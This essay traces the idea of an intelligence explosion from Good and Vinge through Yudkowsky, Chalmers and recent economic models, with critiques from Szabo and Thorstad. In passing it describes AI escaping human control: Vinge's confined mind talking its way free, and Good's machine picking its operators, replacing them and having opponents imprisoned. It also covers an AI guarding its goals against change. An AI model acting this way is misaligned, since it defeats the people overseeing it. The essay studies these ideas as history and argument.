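# The intelligence explosion and the argument that the time before it is decisive

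## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines doing the research that produces better machines. Writers have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, often under the broader and vaguer name of the Singularity. Many have also argued that the years before it are a limited chance to decide what kind of machines go through it. For decades this was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. The possibility is less remote now. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

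Writers have used each term to mean different things, and some of the disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion will happen is about what would count as one.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He inferred that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

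The definition requires the machine to beat the cleverest person at everything intellectual, but the inference depends only on its ability to design machines. The argument would work equally well for a system that was superb at AI research and very bad at poetry, and most current work on the subject is about systems of that kind.

Good did not say in 1965 how fast or how large the explosion would be, but he had been a little more specific in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962). There he imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with great advances in medicine every month. In a note he explained that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before in any science. So the word originally compared speeds and did not imply growth without limit.

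### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "Singularity" its modern sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for a change resulting from the "creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already described accelerating technology as approaching a "singularity" in human history, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature, and wrote that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches.

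Unlike Good's explosion, Vinge's Singularity need not involve an artificial mind. He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which think as people do but much faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are qualitatively better. Vinge doubted that speed alone could make up the difference. He thought a dog's mind running very fast would probably not arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

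Vinge attached two further ideas to the event. He expected the new minds to create still more intelligent ones on an ever shorter timescale, which is Good's explosion, and he called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In one passage he described superhumanity as the essence of the Singularity, and in another he said the essence was the "intellectual runaway". He therefore used one word for a threshold, a process and a limit on foresight. The threshold is the easiest to define. In that sense, the Singularity is the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, whether an explosion comes before it, after it or not at all.

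### Three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" had spread far enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate its senses. His essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives each school a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that our forebears expected the future to be much like their present. His entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives an example of the feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design.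 The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive.

The event-horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the school's core claim is that the future will become stranger than most science fiction once technology improves on those brains. The strong version of the claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind.

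Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that this process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

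The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims contradict one another, as Yudkowsky showed with a forecast for 2099. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like at the end of the century. A believer in smooth curves accepts this because human-level AI is one more milestone along the curve. A believer in the event horizon rejects any such forecast because the forecaster is trying to predict what minds smarter than his own will do. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion rejects it because, after that milestone, machines would drive progress at the speed of electronics, much faster than the old curve predicts.

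The label "event horizon" fits Vinge only loosely. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, which explains the three senses to newcomers, pointed out that his 1993 essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He did not treat the wall as absolute, since he also offered guesses about the world behind it.

### Compute, efficiency and diminishing returns

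Current research is mostly about the third school's loop. Economists in particular describe it as a production process that turns inputs into progress.

Human labour is one input. Another is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Compute comes from chips and data centres, which take years to build, so in the short run a company has to work with roughly the compute it already has.

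Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Because of better methods, training a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text took 1/700 as much compute in 2026 as in 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, although the rate depends a good deal on how it is measured. Chan and colleagues use estimates in which training efficiency doubles every four and a half months.

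Efficiency matters to the loop because it can substitute for extra hardware. If a company halves the compute that an AI researcher needs to run, it can run twice as many on the same chips. In principle, better algorithms, data and code could cause an explosion even if the stock of hardware stayed roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion and focus mostly on it, partly because a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately.

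Diminishing returns work against an intelligence explosion. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour just to keep progressing at the same rate. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. Research also has bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that limit the whole process however fast the other parts become. A three-month training run may be one, since adding researchers does not by itself make it finish sooner.

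### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Like Good's 1962 note, their definition concerns speed and allows for progress to level off later. It doesn't specify how many years of progress must fit into how many months, or what the unit of progress is. They acknowledge in their notes that making the term precise is tricky and still to be done.

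Cunningham and colleagues reserve the same term for a much more extreme case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call a point where this happens a singularity, but it is not necessarily connected with Vinge's. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a toy model that shows how such a point could arise in theory. Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Machines take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

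Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity. If the doublings took two years, then one year, then eight months, then six, and so on, growth would eventually overtake any exponential curve. But the total time would still add up without limit, so capability would be finite on every date. Ord treats this faster-than-exponential growth as a separate class. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity; modellers generally expect growth to hit some limit first. He found that even Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely in a finite world.

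Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a case between ordinary progress and infinite progress. In this case, AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. A company that moves faster because it has bought more chips does not meet this definition.

Full automation of AI research is another separate idea. It means that AI systems do all of the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose research is fully automated and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers at work. If the next doubling needs three times as much effort as the last, the larger workforce takes 1.5 times as long to achieve it, and progress slows down. If it needs only 1.5 times the effort, it takes three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. Acceleration could also begin before full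 automation. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers often conflate these ideas, and they cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is similarly ambiguous. Some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only to one that has fully automated the process. Ord uses it for every degree of AI involvement in building better AI, whether the gains lead to an intelligence explosion or peter out. His usage is more practical because the definition doesn't assume an outcome.

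Four invented cases show how far the terms come apart.

| Case | Full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration | Explosion as Chan and colleagues define it | Explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Yes | No | No | No |
| People and AI share the research; with staff and chips fixed, annual growth creeps from 10% to 11% over a decade | No | Yes | No | No |
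| AI does all the research; the pace rises tenfold on fixed hardware, holds for a year, then falls back near a limit | Yes | Yes, for a time | Yes | No |
| AI does all the research; every doubling takes half as long as the last, without end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, someone who predicts an intelligence explosion by 2030 would be right by one definition and wrong by the other, even if everyone agreed on the facts. The definition also matters for a sceptic who argues that nothing in the physical world grows to infinity. That is a good reason to doubt the fourth case, but it doesn't apply to the third, in which ten years of progress would happen in one. Vinge's Singularity doesn't match any of the columns, because greater-than-human intelligence could arrive even in the first case, slowly, after a long series of increasingly difficult improvements.

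The critical-window claim adds that people can shape advanced AI with reasonable effort before an intelligence explosion, but that doing so would be much harder afterwards, because events would move quickly or because whoever and whatever was then in place would be entrenched. Chan and colleagues warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, described the stakes as a choice between an uncontrolled explosion, which could destroy everything people value, and a controlled one, which would benefit humanity enormously.

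## How early Singularity writers turned a forecast into a call to act

Early writers who expected machines to design better machines disagreed about what people should do before then. Good thought in 1965 that people should hurry to build them. Vinge thought in 1993 that nobody could stop the Singularity, though people could influence how it began. Eliezer Yudkowsky was at first in a greater hurry than either of them, and by 2001 he was working on how to make the first such machine benevolent.

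### Good's docile machine

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He went on to call this machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary film-maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote Good nearly always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition.

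If survival depends on building the machine early, people should hurry, but if the benefit depends on its docility, they should wait until they know how to make it docile. Good expected the machine to tell them how to control it, so they would need to trust it before they could trust its answer. A machine might be reliable enough to answer one question honestly without being safe to put in charge of anything, so the problem isn't hopelessly circular. But the builders would have to reach that first degree of docility without the machine's help.

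Good did not specify in his opening sentence what people needed saving from. Barrat infers that Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and believed that only better thinking could deal with them. Good ended the same paragraph by guessing that man would build "the deus ex machina in his own image", an allusion to the god who arrives by stage machinery to rescue a hopeless plot. But in his 1962 chapter, he predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. They would then have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for these problems.

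Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would be a bargain. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He had argued similarly in 1962. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, but a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and called it "cheap at the price".

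He admitted that these guesses might be wrong. They matter to his advice because they put nearly all of the machine's value and danger just beyond the human level. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as ordinary intelligence, people will have little time to practise on machines of ordinary intelligence first.

Good returned to the problem of control several times, and Luke Muehlhauser collected some of these remarks in a timeline he posted as lukeprog (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the machines might bring about a utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he considered the objection that a machine cannot have proper motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings.

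In the same chapter he wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide, without being asked, to merge into one. He added "Oracles of the world unite!", so it is hard to tell how serious he was.

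By 1970 Good was more worried about who would control whom. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, he proposed an association to study this and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why controlling the power switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. If necessary, it could have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians. In 1982 he raised the possibility of building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of building an ethical one. This brings back the difficulty with the docility condition, because the builders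 would be taking advice on ethics from a machine whose own ethics nobody had settled.

Late in life Good came to doubt his opening sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he submitted a biographical note in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good described the sentence as his words during the Cold War and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He did not work this suspicion out into an argument, and his reason for it was that people would be unable to stop competing, not anything new about the machines.

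### Vinge's avalanche

Vinge had put competition at the centre of his case five years earlier. He argued that each advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He was sure that the Singularity would happen if it was possible, but he allowed that it might not be. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, for example, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

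Vinge also rejected the idea that people could keep the machine under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or binding them with rules, so that people could examine and safely use the results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, which would give the prisoner almost two years to think for each minute of the masters' time. Eventually the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

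Neither argument is conclusive. A company or government would prefer the unrestricted machine only if it expected to keep the benefits, and it might not expect that if it thought the machine would escape. The prisoner story works because a prisoner wants to escape. Vinge assumed that the machine would too, whereas Good had hoped to give it other motives.

Vinge argued that people could neither prevent the Singularity nor confine it, but he added that "we are the initiators". Even the largest avalanche is set off by small things, he wrote, and people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom covers only how the event starts, not whether it takes place or what happens once it is under way, and Vinge hoped only for an outcome "less inimical" than others. He conceded that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge is. His own account of the Singularity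 makes the nudge harder to identify, because choosing between starting points requires some idea of where each one leads, and he had just said that existing models would fail beyond the Singularity.

Vinge examined intelligence amplification, the use of technology to extend human minds, as a way to nudge the outcome. It mainly covers two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence: large computer networks together with their users, and close links between people and computers. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also expected amplification to be much easier than building an artificial mind, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans and engineers could build on that without first working out what a mind is. Amplification would also let people take part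 in the result.

Many of Vinge's proposals were ordinary. He wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving it. He also suggested software that would help a group work better than its individual members. Other proposals involved direct connections to the nervous system, beginning with artificial limbs. Even 100 bits per second into the brain, he wrote, would be of great use to stroke victims who could otherwise use a computer only by choosing from menus. He suggested pursuing much faster connections through experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the electrodes already in place. He did not want anyone to ignore AI research or fund it less.

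Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer. By the end of the essay he was sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This left him preferring amplification because it was easier and people would have a share in it. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors and were kind to those who stayed behind. Even then, he questioned how much a mind that had grown for long enough would still feel for the person it had once been.

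### "As fast as possible"

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life. Within months he had published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

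Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" When another list member suggested that the growth of intelligence might level off, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied with the essay's definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By that measure, a much smarter mind could have thoughts that no human would understand even if they were explained.

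Incomprehensibility is a strange reason to hurry, because if nobody can say anything about life after the Singularity, nobody can say that it will be good. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gave a better reason, the danger of waiting. He considered AI the best means of creating a greater-than-human mind, and nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He argued that people therefore had to build the AI before a war with nanotechnological weapons could destroy them. This repeats Good's survival claim with a different threat. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, which passed without the AI or the war, and preferred 2005. He stressed that these dates were deadlines, not forecasts, and allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

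Yudkowsky called people who worked towards this goal Singularitarians, and defined the goal as the existence of at least one superhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and to take the next step into the future. They were to create a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. Kurzweil later used the word "Singularitarian" much more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

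He thought no single project could afford to write such a program, so he wanted volunteers to develop its basic design in the open, as they had with Linux. An industry would then grow around it, starting with simple tools for finding errors in software. He expected these tools to pay for themselves because information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States. A non-profit Singularity Institute would fund the first prototype and the final project. He imagined starting with one or two full-time developers, growing to a couple of dozen staff, and later relying on Silicon Valley millionaires for most of the money.

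The plan gave the public little role. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly, and advised his readers to oppose attempts to regulate AI or, if these succeeded, to evade them. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or China. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the Internet, largely because it would be a tempting target for regulators. He wrote that the easiest and safest path needed politicians who did not interfere and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else", but admitted that this path was probably not available, since the idea would spread whether he wanted it to or not. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, was more cheerful. He wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", though he added,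 "Or at least that's the idea."

### From speed to design

The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in July 2000. In a note at the top of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that much of it had since become obsolete. The Institute still meant to build a seed AI, but it did not intend to work in the open and might not need an industry at all. A private research team would design the AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might need fewer resources than he had thought.

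The plan had described a seed AI that would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next". The more important change came in 2001, when Yudkowsky treated that decision as the problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote that, beyond creating a human-equivalent or superhuman mind, there was the question of whether creating it would benefit the world. He set out to describe the features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". He also analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's, and how far those differences would depend on its designers.

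People who wanted to build a superintelligent machine quickly could ignore the question of its aims as long as they expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to arrive at good aims without help. But if its aims depend on its design, a fast project with the wrong design can cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. I. J. Good had already written in 1959 that giving the machines the right aim was the important thing. Yudkowsky tried to figure out how a mind with the right aims would work internally. He was soon dissatisfied with his early work, and later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete.

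In a later statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and described its task as finding out how to make the consequences good rather than bad. It did not claim to know whether things would go well, because "If the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." The danger it described was indifference rather than a robot rebellion. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI with other uses for those resources could harm them without bearing them ill will.

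By 2007 Yudkowsky had a short argument for why this work was urgent. All human minds have much the same architecture, so they occupy one small dot in the space of possible minds, and "AI" refers to everything outside that dot. It therefore makes no sense to ask what an AI would do without specifying which AI, and the impact of an intelligence explosion would depend on exactly what kind of mind went through it. Almost nobody was paying serious attention to this, so he thought a little more effort could make a very large difference.

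Yudkowsky used the example of Gandhi to explain why the first mind should matter so much. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want to now. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with. The goals of the first such mind might then decide the future of all intelligent life that comes from Earth.

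The example makes it plausible that an advanced mind would guard its goals, but it gives less reason to expect this of an early, clumsy one, which might change its goals by accident. It also assumes that one mind gets far enough ahead for its goals to prevail over everyone else's. The argument that more effort would matter a great deal because few people work on the problem assumes that the effort can achieve something. An unexplored field may be full of easy discoveries, or nobody may yet know enough to begin.

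### Szabo's objections

The computer scientist Nick Szabo had friends in the movement but disagreed with them. Around 2010 he granted that computers can help make themselves smarter, and pointed out that they had been doing so since engineers wrote the first compilers and circuit-design programs. He also granted that the resulting growth might be exponential or even faster for a time, and that it might speed up the economy. But he called "the Singularity" incoherent, "basically a religious idea", and a convenient way to market AI research to investors who like long-shot bets.

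One of his reasons was that computing needs particles, and the number within reach can grow only as fast as people or machines spread through space, so all runaway growth must eventually slow. He was also unconvinced by the appeal to unpredictability, because the stock market and the weather are hard to predict too, and futurists have a poor record on everything. A reader replied to the physical argument that known physics leaves room for so many more doublings of computing power that the limit hardly matters. That seems right for an intelligence explosion, because one that levels off after a great deal of progress would still fit Chan and colleagues' definition.

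Szabo's more fundamental objection was economic. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, first arithmetic, later accounting and typesetting. He therefore expected specialised machines to easily outcompete any general intelligence. He also did not expect machine learning to produce runaway improvement, because machines could learn about the world only as well as they could simulate it. He gave the example of John Koza, who had spent some 20 years on programs that evolve other programs. By Szabo's count, this work had produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate.

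If Szabo was right, the Institute's case for urgency was weak, because progress would be spread over many narrow machines, each improving at its own rate, and no first mind's goals would settle everything. Later progress has undercut this part of his critique. He wrote that stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer, but the general-purpose language models that now write software learned much of what they can do from such text. The Institute's argument also requires a single mind to pull ahead of all the others, and the success of these models doesn't show that this will happen.

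## The argument that machines designing machines would run away

Good argued in two sentences that a machine able to design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the idea was important and regretted that academics had mostly ignored it. In *The Singularity* (2010), he set out the reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

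### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers called a machine "AI" if it was at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it was more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
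4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on the research, and a machine's lack of interest in building a successor. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented AI++.

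He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might forbid the research, and an AI+ might work out that creating something more intelligent than itself was not in its interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not prevent the creation of AI or AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. In 1993, Vinge had made much the same point about competition.

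By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. These long limits make the premises easier to believe, but they also weaken the conclusion. If AI++ arrived sixty years after human-level AI, and no month ever brought a year's worth of progress, Chalmers would still be right, but Chan and colleagues would not call that an intelligence explosion. Chalmers did think that years were a reasonable guess for the later steps, since AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but that is an extra assumption about speed.

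### Getting past the human level

Chalmers expected human-level AI mainly because he considered the brain a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, so he could set aside some philosophers' objection that a simulated brain would not understand anything or be conscious, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world either way.

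He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and that anyone considering the argument would necessarily live on one of them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason.

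In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Expectations have changed a lot since then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

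The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Someone who accepts human-level AI but rejects AI+ has to believe that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, or that human engineering can go no further than exactly that point. Either is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence.

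### The proportionality thesis

The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's. Chalmers supposed that the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, and that each machine can create another that exceeds it by at least as much. After enough generations, the result is AI++. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis.

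If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no generation will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that gains could shrink in this way, and Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking steps. That keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines could keep making full-sized gains. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

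His own evidence for it was thin. He observed that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He added that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. Thorstad is right about the example, so the thesis has little support, though it may still be true.

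Chalmers himself repeated a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Presumably no such explosion would happen, because pupils' brains can absorb only so much. The two arguments have the same form, so any difference between them must lie in the facts about building AI.

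Another worry is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of ranking all minds from less to more intelligent, which some forecasts of an explosion rely on. Chalmers had anticipated this objection with a version of his argument that does not mention intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and he suggested programming. Other abilities would then improve if they tend to rise with programming ability, or if better programmers can build systems that have them. He thought this more plausible for science than for happiness. In this version, progress could run away in AI research and whatever it helps with, while other abilities changed little.

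### A pile of uranium

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) put the question in economic terms. If an AI uses its thinking to get more hardware, run faster or find better algorithms, the important number is how much additional thinking it gains as a result. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942.

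In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of neutrons each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's team held the reaction back with rods that absorbed neutrons, then pulled one rod out a few inches at a time. After every pull but the last, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last pull it kept climbing, because *k* had reached 1.0006. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the count to level off again.

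The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of atoms that had already split. Without these, *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the late neutrons arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought an AI might resemble this faster reaction if it could rewrite its own software or get hold of existing hardware, because it could then benefit from its improvements without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

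He described three possible outcomes. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain is so much harder to get than the last that even millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system matters much. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1, the result is an "intelligence explosion", in which one system improves itself far too fast for the rest of the world to keep up.

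Yudkowsky did not offer Fermi's nuclear pile as evidence that minds behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance at which layer of bricks the pile would become self-sustaining, and nobody can make a comparable prediction for AI. An AI could also work around an obstacle, whereas uranium cannot remove the control rods that stop its chain reaction.

### Evolution and chess

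Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mainly from human evolution. He argued that if every improvement in intelligence required exponentially more work than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically on the way to modern humans. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that this was extremely oversimplified. He later added that hominid brains had kept growing for millions of years, and inferred that additional brain tissue had become more and more beneficial.

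This is some evidence against a fizzle just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about how hard engineers will find the work. Yudkowsky's more useful point about evolution is that people have invented farming, science and computers but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so it may improve faster than human history suggests.

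Both sides have used chess as evidence. Yudkowsky listed the improvement of chess programs among the records that people argue about, and in 2017 he drew two lessons from the game. First, he argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had disproved the idea that no single system can get much further than human civilisation does by working together. The second lesson came from a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who agreed on their moves in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine so inefficiently that a machine could outdo a thousand people without having the power of a thousand brains.

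Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

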